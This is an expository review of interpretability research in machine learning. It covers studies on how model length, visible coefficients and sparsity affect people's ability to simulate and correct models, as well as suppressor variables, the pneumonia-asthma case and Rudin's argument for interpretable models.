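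A preference for several reasons over one is not always a bias. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* points out that several arguments can make a stronger case than one, logically as well as psychologically. This is true when each argument supports the conclusion by itself. The conditions of a rule, however, must all hold before the rule applies, so people who read them as separate reasons will overestimate the support they provide. A preference for longer rules is therefore a weak reason to give people longer rules. Kliegr, whose 2017 doctoral thesis describes these experiments in more detail, concluded that more concise rule models would reduce many of the biases.

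### Ratings, test scores and mental models

In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare models by how understandable they seemed. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students preferred larger models for a dataset on labour agreements and smaller ones for a dataset on contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that the students knew more about work than about lenses, so extra steps clarified the decisions about labour agreements but got in the way of those about lenses. They measured opinions and did not test whether anyone could use the models. They also did not vary length separately from format. The models came from several algorithms, some of which produced trees and others rules, and the students considered trees more understandable.

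An older study of doctors has the same limitation. In 1993, Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a model that showed a weight for every input variable, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis. They may have liked the extra variables, the weights or the layout. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues varied length more directly by offering consumers explanations that named three or six variables. They concluded that consumers tolerate moderate complexity, but they too studied which explanations people liked.

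Results differ when researchers measure performance. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had people solve problems with each format and recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables, which lay out the combinations of conditions in a grid, did best on all three. Larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers, though the relationship was weaker in some parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, tested only decision trees and also found that people did worse as complexity increased.

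Mental models are harder to test, because a person can predict a system's output without knowing how it works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied them in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, where 17 people used a music recommender for up to eight songs. The system found listeners with similar tastes, then used a vote among 100 decision trees to choose songs by other artists those listeners liked. After each song, participants said why they thought the system had picked it. The researchers scored their knowledge from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones.

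The recommender worked the same way for everyone, but the explanations on paper differed in soundness and completeness. Soundness was how truthfully each part described the system. The soundest version showed four of the 100 trees, while the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single variable, such as loudness. Completeness was how much of the system the explanation covered. The most complete version showed 15 similar listeners instead of 5, and added a confidence score and a flow chart of the whole process.

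In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the four highest scores. The researchers had expected medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most people in that group had some of the lowest scores. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Participants with highly complete explanations correctly named 5.5 variables on average, compared with 4.3 for the others, and made fewer false claims about variables (4.6 against 6.3). People whose explanations were highly sound but incomplete had some of the worst scores. Those with the soundest explanations also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the rest.

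Each group had only four or five people, so a few individuals could account for these differences. The more complete explanations added both more of the same information, such as additional listeners, and new kinds of information, such as a flow chart, so we can't tell which helped. The scoring may also have favoured longer explanations because they gave people more correct things to say.

### How much of the conflict remains

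Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. A longer rule can take more time to apply and still seem more convincing, so Fürnkranz and colleagues' results are compatible with those of the simulation studies. Kulesza and colleagues' study gives more direct evidence that such outcomes can diverge. The group with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average knowledge score, yet its members gave the three lowest ratings of trust. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness. The apartment-price experiments varied the number of input variables to test another outcome, whether people noticed a model's mistakes.

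Kulesza and colleagues measured what people knew, so preference can't explain their main result. It conflicts with the claim that a shorter explanation of the same system is always better. In the decision-set experiments, the rules on the screen were the whole model, so a shorter set meant a simpler model. In the music study, a shorter explanation left out more of a recommender that was just as complicated. Researchers who shorten an explanation without simplifying the model therefore can't rely on the decision-set results.

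The ratings of understandability are harder to reconcile. Lage and colleagues' participants found decision sets about aliens' diets harder to use as the sets grew, while Allahyari and Lavesson's students considered larger models of labour agreements more understandable. Prior knowledge could explain the difference, since participants had none about the aliens. This would fit Doshi-Velez and Kim's suspicion that experts may prefer somewhat larger models. But Allahyari and Lavesson compared only two datasets, which differed in more than their familiarity to students.

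## The number of input variables: the apartment-price experiments

In most of the studies above, the longer model also gave different reasons or different answers, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing everyone nearly the same predictions and changing only what people saw of the model. A short, visible formula helped people work out what the model would predict. It didn't make them follow the model more closely, and in three of the four experiments people who saw the formula were worse at correcting a serious mistake by the model.

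The experiments had 3,800 participants in total, all from Mechanical Turk. The researchers preregistered each experiment, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before they collected the data.

### The same prices from four models

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. For each apartment they saw eight input variables: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most participants also had help from a linear model, which is a weighted sum like the one in the loan example. Its weights are called coefficients.

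The design was two by two. The model used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only which variables went into it. A fifth group had no model. People with a two-variable model had more information about each apartment than the model used. This is common in practice, and psychologists call it the broken-leg problem, after the example of a model that accurately predicts when someone goes to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg.

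To make the two models agree, the researchers first fitted the two-variable model and rounded its coefficients. They then kept those coefficients in the larger model and fitted only the other six. Each model explained 82 percent of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and used apartments for which the models' rounded predictions matched, with one exception described below.

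Participants practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's prediction, made their own estimate and then learned the real price. For each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price themselves. If m is the model's prediction, g the participant's guess at it, u the participant's own estimate and a the actual price, the three main measures are

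simulation error = |m − g|, deviation = |m − u|, prediction error = |a − u|.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the test:

| Model | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight variables, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
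| Two variables, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight variables, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

### Predicting the model and following it

As the researchers had expected, people simulated the two-variable model with visible coefficients best. The number of variables mattered far more when the coefficients were visible: the gap in error between the small and large models was $129,000, compared with $33,000 when they were hidden. Showing the coefficients helped with two variables, but with eight, people who could read the whole formula guessed its output slightly worse than people who had only seen some of its past predictions.

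Someone with the eight-variable model could have got its price right for all ten apartments by ignoring six of the terms and rounding the result, because both models had the same two main coefficients. But nothing told people that they could skip those terms. Even people with the two-variable model missed its price by $132,000 on average, although exact arithmetic would have given them the right answer every time, so many of them were probably estimating by eye. In these experiments, the number of variables was a good predictor of how accurately people could simulate a model, but only when they could see its coefficients.

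The second hypothesis was that people would follow the visible two-variable model more closely than the hidden eight-variable one, but they did not. Their estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 with the two-variable model and $151,000 with the eight-variable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). Following the models more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the models missed the real prices of these apartments by only about $180,000 on average, while the people who used them missed by well over $230,000. People with a model were still much more accurate than people without one.

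People with the visible two-variable model said they were more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect this confidence. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference was smaller and no longer significant in the second experiment.

That experiment tested whether New York's high prices had confused people. The researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, to match typical American prices, and recruited 750 new participants. The pattern was almost the same. The average simulation error was $12,000 with two variables and $26,000 with eight when the model was visible, and $20,000 and $22,000 when it was hidden. Again, people followed the visible two-variable model no more closely than the hidden eight-variable one.

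### An overpriced apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were there to find out whether people would notice a bad prediction. The two-variable model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Apartment 12 had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000, for a prediction of $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the prediction would be $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, nearly half of the predicted price, even though they take up space that a buyer would probably rather use for something else. The eight-variable model predicted $1,475,960. Both predictions round to $1.5 million, which is the figure all participants with a model saw.

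The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no real price, but two real apartments in the study suggest how large the formula's error might be. Both had one bedroom and 750 square feet. The one with a single bathroom sold for $849,000, and the formula's prediction was only $9,000 too low. The one with two bathrooms, apartment 11, sold for $649,000, and the formula's prediction of $1,190,000 was $541,000 too high. Extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, so the bathroom coefficient is a misleading guide to how much another bathroom alone adds to the price.

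People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price for apartment 12 than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The researchers had predicted only that the groups would differ in how well they corrected such mistakes. Privately, they expected people who saw the coefficients to do better, because those people could see that adding $350,000 per bathroom would go wrong for an apartment like this. For the second experiment, the researchers preregistered the direction found in the first, and they got the same result with stronger evidence (p < 0.001).

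The results for apartment 11 were less clear. It was the only apartment for which the two models' predictions rounded to different prices ($1.2 million and $1.1 million). Seeing the coefficients didn't significantly change how far people moved from the model's price in either experiment, but people who saw them ended up further from the real price in both. People with a model also did worse on this apartment than people without one. The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

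These measures are better at showing whether people corrected the model's mistake than whether they understood it. Someone who distrusts all computer models and lowers every estimate would seem to have found the mistake in apartment 12, and in the first two experiments even someone who raised the price would have been scored as deviating from the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a better estimate doesn't show that a person knew why the model was wrong. Comparing the groups is still informative because people were assigned to them at random, so general distrust should be about equally common in each.

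The number of variables had a less consistent effect than the visibility of the coefficients. According to tables in the appendix of the 2021 version, the number of variables had no significant effect on how far people moved from the price of apartment 12 in the first experiment, a borderline effect in the second (p = 0.045) and a clearer one in the third (p = 0.001). The researchers concluded that it did not seem to matter much for detecting mistakes, and used only the two-variable model in their fourth experiment. There is good evidence that the number of variables affects simulation, but its effect on error detection is still rather uncertain after these experiments.

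### Estimating before seeing the model

The third experiment changed the order of the tasks. Its 1,000 participants first estimated the prices of all twelve apartments without knowing that they would later see a model. They then went through the apartments again, and for each one they saw their earlier estimate and the model's prediction before giving a final estimate. They did not have to guess the model's prediction first.

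This order allowed the researchers to measure weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

If someone first estimates $900,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5. Unlike plain deviation, this measure distinguishes people who changed their minds because of the model from people who already agreed with it.

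The researchers collected all the first estimates before showing people the model because of a problem in a pilot study, where people saw the model after each apartment. Those with the visible two-variable model soon began making first estimates close to its predictions, apparently because they had learned the coefficients and were applying them to new apartments. This would have spoiled the measurement, but it is also a benefit of a short formula that people can remember it and use it themselves.

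On the ordinary apartments, weight of advice averaged 0.64 for the visible two-variable model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-variable one, not a significant difference (p = 0.205). Another group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and averaged 0.61, so the label made no difference either.

Across all four model groups, the two visible models averaged 0.64 and the hidden ones 0.55 and 0.60, and the appendix lists the overall effect of visibility as significant (p = 0.001). But in the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates about $12,000 further from the model's prices on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Visible coefficients can apparently make people follow a model slightly more or slightly less, depending on the procedure. The number of variables had no significant effect on following in any of the first three experiments.

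The main surprise was apartment 12. People who saw the coefficients now corrected its price about as much as everyone else (p = 0.847).

### Information overload and the highlighted warning

One of the two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give for the change is information overload, meaning that people fail to notice an odd detail because there is so much on the screen. This limit on attention differs from the working-memory limits behind cognitive chunks. In the third experiment, people studied each apartment before any coefficients appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing the three bathrooms.

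The other reason is anchoring. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could simulate the model well had just written down a price that was far too high. People with a hidden model tended to guess a lower prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would take the strange layout into account. This mistaken belief about the model may have helped them correct its error. In the third experiment, people were looking at their own first estimate instead.

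The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, was designed to separate these reasons. It dropped the simulation step, so people had no guess of their own to anchor on. For the strange apartments, half of them saw a highlighted warning to take the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms into account. The experiment reused apartment 12 and added a more extreme one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula gives $1,140,000 for the new apartment, with the bathrooms contributing $1,050,000 before the subtraction.

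| Two-variable model | Average estimate, 726 sq ft | Average estimate, 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected both prices less. Anchoring on a simulated price can't fully explain this, because nobody had simulated the model. The warning lowered estimates in both groups. Among people who were warned, the difference between visible and hidden coefficients disappeared for the first apartment and was no longer significant for the second (p = 0.101). Even so, an estimate of $1.27 million was probably still much too high, judging by the real apartment with two bathrooms.

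These results fit the overload explanation but don't establish it. The visible model in this experiment had only two coefficients and a constant. If clutter were the main problem, eight coefficients should hide the strange layout much better than two, and the researchers saw no strong sign of this in their earlier data. People may also have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted the price because the formula seemed to justify it. The instructions told them that each bathroom "is worth $350,000", which sounds like a fact about the market. A warning would help these people too, because it would tell them that the usual calculation might not apply. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would have had to record where people looked or ask what they had noticed. They list the lack of such measures as a limitation.

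After the fourth experiment, the researchers went back to the first two for further support. In both, people who saw the eight-variable model's workings, and so had the most information, had the largest simulation errors, deviations and prediction errors. These comparisons were post hoc, and the researchers chose at least one of them after looking at a graph, so the p-values are too low. Still, the same group did worst in two separate samples, which is unlikely to be chance alone. The difference in simulation error was large, but the difference in prediction error was at most $16,000 in the first experiment, or about 1 percent of the average price, and about 3 percent in the second.

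Based on these results, designers could warn people about unusual inputs, ask for an estimate before showing the model, or hide the coefficients until someone wants them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they used the visible coefficients to invent apartments that the model would overprice. Seeing the formula may therefore help an analyst find a model's weak points, even if it distracts someone who only wants to price one apartment.

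### Tree diagrams, formulas and hidden models

The apartment experiments used one kind of model and lay participants. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared several kinds in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022) and recruited people who worked in the relevant field. Researchers usually class decision trees and linear models as interpretable, and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, as black boxes. Bell and colleagues asked whether people found the supposedly interpretable models easier to explain, which they defined as predicting and understanding a model's output.

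Two surveys had 168 participants each. People in education used models that predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of school. People in real estate used models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Every participant used one black box and one interpretable model, which was either a decision tree shown as a diagram or a linear model shown with its formula and cut-off. Some participants also saw a chart for the black box made with SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction into contributions from each input variable. For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house and named the variable that mattered most to the model overall.

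Neither task showed a significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes in either survey. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Some individual models differed greatly, however. In the housing survey, 71 of 84 people with the linear formula correctly named the builder's grade of the house as the most important variable, as did 75 of 88 with the SHAP chart. Of the 76 people with the tree, 30 chose one variable, 24 another and 20 a third, so at most 30 were right. Many of them chose the variable at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom. It is easy to mistake the variable in a tree's first question for the most important one, but a variable can also matter because it appears in many later questions.

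This is weaker evidence against interpretable models than it may seem, because even people given a black box saw how important each variable was to the model overall. In the version without SHAP, darker shading marked the more important variables, so a person could answer the second question by finding the darkest row. The first question had only two possible answers, so a guess would be right half the time. General knowledge would help further, since students with poor grades in their first year are more likely to fail later. In the apartment experiments, people had to name a price, and seeing the two-variable formula gave them a clear advantage. Failing to find a difference with one yes-or-no question per model doesn't show that the models were equally easy to predict.

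Bell and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the second question too. Participants saw a particular student or house but were asked about the model as a whole, and some answered about that student or house instead.

The researchers also explain their results partly by information overload. Participants reported being confused about a third of the time, and in the education survey, confused participants were worse at predicting outputs, except when they had the black box with no extra explanation. People who weren't confused did best when they had more information. This suggests that detail helps some readers and hinders others. But the researchers did not control who was confused, and someone who finds such tasks hard may report confusion and make mistakes whatever they are shown.

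### Related studies since 2024

No direct replication of the apartment experiments seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The study with the most similar materials is *(De)Noise* (2024), which was preregistered and used the same apartment data and a linear model. It aimed to make people's estimates more consistent and did not compare visible with hidden coefficients.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) does make that kind of comparison, for predictions of bicycle demand. People who had seen how the model worked had an average error of 108.75, against 115.90 for people with a black box, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Differences in prediction error were similarly small for ordinary apartments. An average over many predictions doesn't show whether people caught the model's occasional large mistakes.

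In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated values such as house prices with the help of similar examples. Less technical participants struggled to grasp the factors in a linear regression. One participant used the examples to correct the model, setting a higher price than it recommended because it had underpriced all the similar houses on the screen.

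## Models with few variables that mislead their readers

The apartment formula was wrong about some apartments, and a careful reader could have noticed. But a reader can work out every output of an accurate model and still draw false conclusions about the world from it. The models below mislead because of how their input variables are related in the data. Unlike some small circuits that researchers extract from neural networks, they can't be unfaithful, because the reader sees exactly what the computer runs.

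### A large weight on an irrelevant variable

Suppose that x1 = signal + noise, that x2 = noise, and that the task is to predict the signal. The perfect model is x1 − x2. It gives x2 as large a weight as x1, although x2 alone carries no information about the signal. If x2 were half the noise, the perfect model would be x1 − 2x2, and x2 would have the larger weight. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor, a variable that is statistically unrelated to the target but improves predictions by removing unwanted variation from another variable.

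Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014 in work on brain imaging. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a medical example in which a disease is equally common in both sexes but the normal level of its marker differs between them. As an illustration with invented numbers, the healthy level could be 10 in men and 14 in women, with the disease adding 3.

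| Patient | Marker | Marker, minus 4 for women |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy man | 10 | 10 |
| Man with the disease | 13 | 13 |
| Healthy woman | 14 | 10 |
| Woman with the disease | 17 | 13 |

If the four groups are equally large, no cut-off on the marker alone gets more than three-quarters of the diagnoses right. A model that subtracts 4 for women and uses a cut-off of 11.5 gets them all right. A doctor could run this model in her head and answer any counterfactual question about it, but she would be wrong to take the −4 to mean that women get the disease less often.

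Making the model sparser wouldn't help, because it has only two variables and needs both. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) accept that a sparse model leaves fewer variables to investigate, but point out that any remaining variable could be a suppressor. They also warn against assuming that a hiring model with a weight on race or sex must favour one group, since the weight may cancel a difference in some other variable. In the medical example, someone who removed sex to make the model fairer but kept the same cut-off would diagnose every woman with the disease.

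One remedy is to measure how each variable varies with the model's output instead of reading its weight. The average output in the table is 11.5 for both sexes, so the covariance between sex and output is zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, prove that the suppressor's covariance with the output is also zero in a similar two-variable problem. However, a reader can't calculate the covariance from the formula alone, because it also depends on the data.

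The weight is useful for deciding which measurements a clinic must collect, because the model fails without sex. Someone looking for causes of the disease needs the covariance, which shows that sex is unrelated to it. It is unclear how often suppressors cause problems in practice. Wilming and colleagues, who used artificial data, say the effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

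### A missing variable that matters

If a bank's past customers all paid a fifth of their salary in tax, a model that approves anyone earning over $50,000 makes the same decisions about them as one that approves anyone paying over $10,000 in tax. A training method that penalises extra variables will keep only one of the two, and a reader might conclude that the dropped variable has nothing to do with repayment. The two models' decisions can differ only for people who pay a different share of their salary in tax, such as someone who earns $60,000 but pays none, and the bank's data can't show which model is right about them.

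The same thing happens when variables are close but not perfect copies, and real variables are rarely perfect copies. The lasso, a standard way to fit a sparse linear model, penalises the total size of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied a simple case where the outcome depends strongly on a hidden quantity and less strongly on a visible variable. The data contain two slightly noisy measurements of the hidden quantity. They proved that, with enough data, the lasso almost always selects one of these measurements first, with equal probability for each, and selects the weaker variable before the other measurement.

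Refitting the model many times can make the misunderstanding worse. In stability selection, researchers run the lasso on many random halves of the data and count how often each variable appears. In Faletto and Bien's case, each of the two good measurements tends to appear half the time and the weaker variable nearly always, so the weaker variable ranks first. They also simulated 200 observations with ten close stand-ins for an important hidden quantity and ten weaker variables. Any one of the stand-ins would have been the best single variable for prediction, but the selections were divided among them, so many of the weaker variables ranked higher. Faletto and Bien instead count how often at least one member of a correlated group appears, which requires knowing or estimating the groups.

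Another response is to look at every good model. Many models can fit the same data well, a problem the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) explains that this leaves it unclear which model to interpret. The set of nearly optimal models is called the Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for listing the whole set for sparse trees, which lets a researcher check whether a variable matters in most good trees or only in the one she happened to get. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) applies the idea to sparse linear models. In one of its tests, variable 599 replaced variable 600 and had a similar importance score, which suggests that the two were almost interchangeable.

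This addresses the false conclusion about the missing variable, but the reader now has to understand a summary of many models. Counting the variables in any one of them doesn't measure how hard the summary is to understand.

### Asthma in the pneumonia model

The pneumonia model that Lipton discusses, in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of death, comes from a 1990s project that aimed to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with a generalized additive model, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

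An additive model gives each input variable its own curve, reads a score off each curve and adds the scores up. Here the total is the log-odds of death, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of dying:

log-odds = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(temperature) + …

A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A baseline log-odds of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent. Being over 85 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If all other variables contribute zero, a patient with both has log-odds of at least about −0.85, or a risk of at least about 30 percent. Caruana and colleagues also allowed a few terms that depend on two variables, which they displayed as heat maps.

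The asthma term is misleading because it combines the effect of the illness with the effect of its treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home and 5 percent would die in intensive care, while 10 percent of other patients die with ordinary treatment. If hospitals send all asthmatics to intensive care, the data will show a death rate of 5 percent for asthmatics and 10 percent for other patients, and an accurate model will reproduce those rates. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore says the original model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what happens under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

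The 1990s team found the asthma problem because one of their methods produced readable rules. Their most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset these scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a type of linear model, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The team still chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to fix the problem in a neural network, but couldn't tell what other mistakes it contained. The logistic regression had the same problem, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

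According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, anyone could have questioned the asthma rule, but it took the project's doctors to suggest why the data supported it. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, but these terms are less obviously odd, and no one had noticed them in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care. A reader who didn't know how hospitals treat chest pain could easily believe that a history of chest pain itself lowers the risk.

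The asthma case is a good example of readability exposing a serious error, but it isn't evidence for using few variables. The 2015 model used all 46 input variables and had 56 terms. It was readable because each term had its own graph, which an expert could delete or redraw without retraining the model. Dropping asthma and retraining would have changed the curves of correlated variables, and some of the same pattern might have reappeared in variables where it looked less suspicious. The case also wasn't an experiment, so it doesn't show how often doctors would find such errors. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the formula were often worse at correcting its mistake.

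### What very sparse additive models leave out

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways to train additive models. The most informative comparison is between two versions of a method that builds each variable's curve from many small decision trees. The dense version cycles through the variables, fitting a tree on each one to the remaining errors. The sparse version always adds a tree for whichever variable reduces the error most, so it relies heavily on a few strong variables and gives little or no weight to those whose information other variables already provide.

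Chang and colleagues trained the dense and sparse versions on COMPAS data, which record whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, were arrested again, and on US census data, to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The two versions' ranking scores, described above, differed by no more than 0.002 on either dataset. In the COMPAS data, however, the dense model's curves showed clear effects of race and sex, while the sparse model's were almost flat. Someone who read only the sparse model might conclude that the data contained no racial disparity, even though the model could be reflecting it through variables correlated with race. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell which version is causally right, but they prefer the dense one for finding possible bias that people can then investigate.

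The table gives the percentage change in cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is larger when a model gives a lower probability to the actual outcome. The first comparison shows the effect of replacing the dense model with the sparse one, and the second shows the effect of removing only race from the dense model.

| Group | People | Sparse model | Dense model without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
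| Black | 3,175 | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 31 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| Native American | 11 | −2.3% | +1.4% |
| Census: everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| White | 27,816 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 3,124 | +5.4% | +1.0% |
| Native American | 311 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Other | 271 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

A variable that matters only to a small group hardly affects the average loss, so a method that favors fewer variables can drop it. Removing race from the census model raised the overall loss by less than 0.2 percent but raised the loss for Native Americans by 5.6 percent. Removing sex raised the loss by 5.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men.

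The comparison between the sparse and dense models is less convincing. The COMPAS data include only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, so the results for those groups could easily be due to chance. In the census data, the sparse model was worse for every group. It was nearly as much worse for white people as for black people, and only the two smallest groups stood out.

Chang and colleagues also use "sparse" in an unusual sense. They removed all the curves from a trained model, put them back one at a time, most useful first, and measured how quickly the error fell. A model is sparse on this measure if a few curves account for most of the drop in error, even if it uses every variable.

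Sparsity also didn't always make the curves less accurate. In a further test, Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from known curves and checked how well each method recovered them. The sparse tree method did much worse than the dense one in the worst case, averaging 23 against 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. But another method that was nearly as sparse did best, with 54. How a method achieves sparsity seems to matter, as well as how sparse the result is.

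### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018) makes the best-known case for using such models anyway. The usual alternative is a black box, a model too complicated or too secret to read, plus a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, since if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even a second model that closely matches the black box's predictions may use different variables. For example, it could use a defendant's race when the black box used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race.

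Rudin argues that when data consist of meaningful variables, simple models are often about as accurate as black boxes, which many people accept because they expect them to be more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. The most accurate models in the end were sparse. More generally, Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

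The main example is COMPAS, which is also the name of a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. An algorithm called CORELS found a rule list with similar error rates on the Broward County data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
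4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The commercial tool needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error on their form, compared with about 3 percent for a list that needs three entries. A judge can also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can consider it separately. The tool leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

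This argument is strong where a readable model is as accurate, and it deals well with the asthma problem, since people can see the term and correct it. Rudin doesn't treat sparsity as a universal measure of interpretability, and says it makes no sense for the pixels of an image. Rudin also concedes that a small change to the data can produce a completely different model, but sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it doesn't justify inferring from the CORELS list that race is unrelated to arrest, because age and criminal record may stand in for race.

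Wilming and colleagues cite Rudin when they argue that suppressors refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. The objection is only partly right, because Rudin is concerned with how a model works, not how the world works, and how the sex-adjusted diagnosis works is perfectly clear. Black boxes have the same problem. When Wilming and colleagues tested popular explanation methods on artificial images, several, including SHAP, gave importance to an area that contained no information about the answer. Suppressors are therefore a reason to be careful with sparse models, but they give little reason to prefer a black box with an explanation.

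Chang and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for the proposed rule. A sparse model can match a complicated one on average and still do worse for a few hundred people in a dataset of thirty thousand. A regulator who compared only overall accuracy would count the two as equal. The regulator would also have to compare accuracy within each group, and some groups may be too small for a reliable answer.

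## Counting the steps a reader must carry out

The CORELS rule list for predicting arrests has the same four rules for every defendant, but applying it takes more steps for some than for others. The reader can stop at the first rule for a man of 19, but has to go through the whole list for a man of 40 with a clean record. An operation count captures this difference, while counts of rules, input variables and bits miss it.

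If people simulate a model by carrying out its steps, the number of steps should predict how long they take and how often they make mistakes. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, preregistered both predictions and tested them on 1,000 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific.

### Trees, sums and networks worked out by hand

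To count operations, the researchers ran each trained model and recorded every arithmetic or logical instruction. Each question in a decision tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the current box is an endpoint, and choosing a branch. In their example, a tree given the inputs a = −80 and b = 200 reaches an endpoint after five questions and 17 operations. With a = −64 and b = 115, it takes ten questions and 32 operations. Both totals equal 3d + 2, where d is the number of questions on the path.

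The steps a computer carries out aren't quite the same as the steps a reader carries out. Checking whether a box is an endpoint counts as much as multiplying −218 by 0.2, though a person can do it at a glance. This hardly affects comparisons between paths in a tree, because every question adds the same three operations, but it makes comparisons between a tree and a weighted sum much less meaningful.

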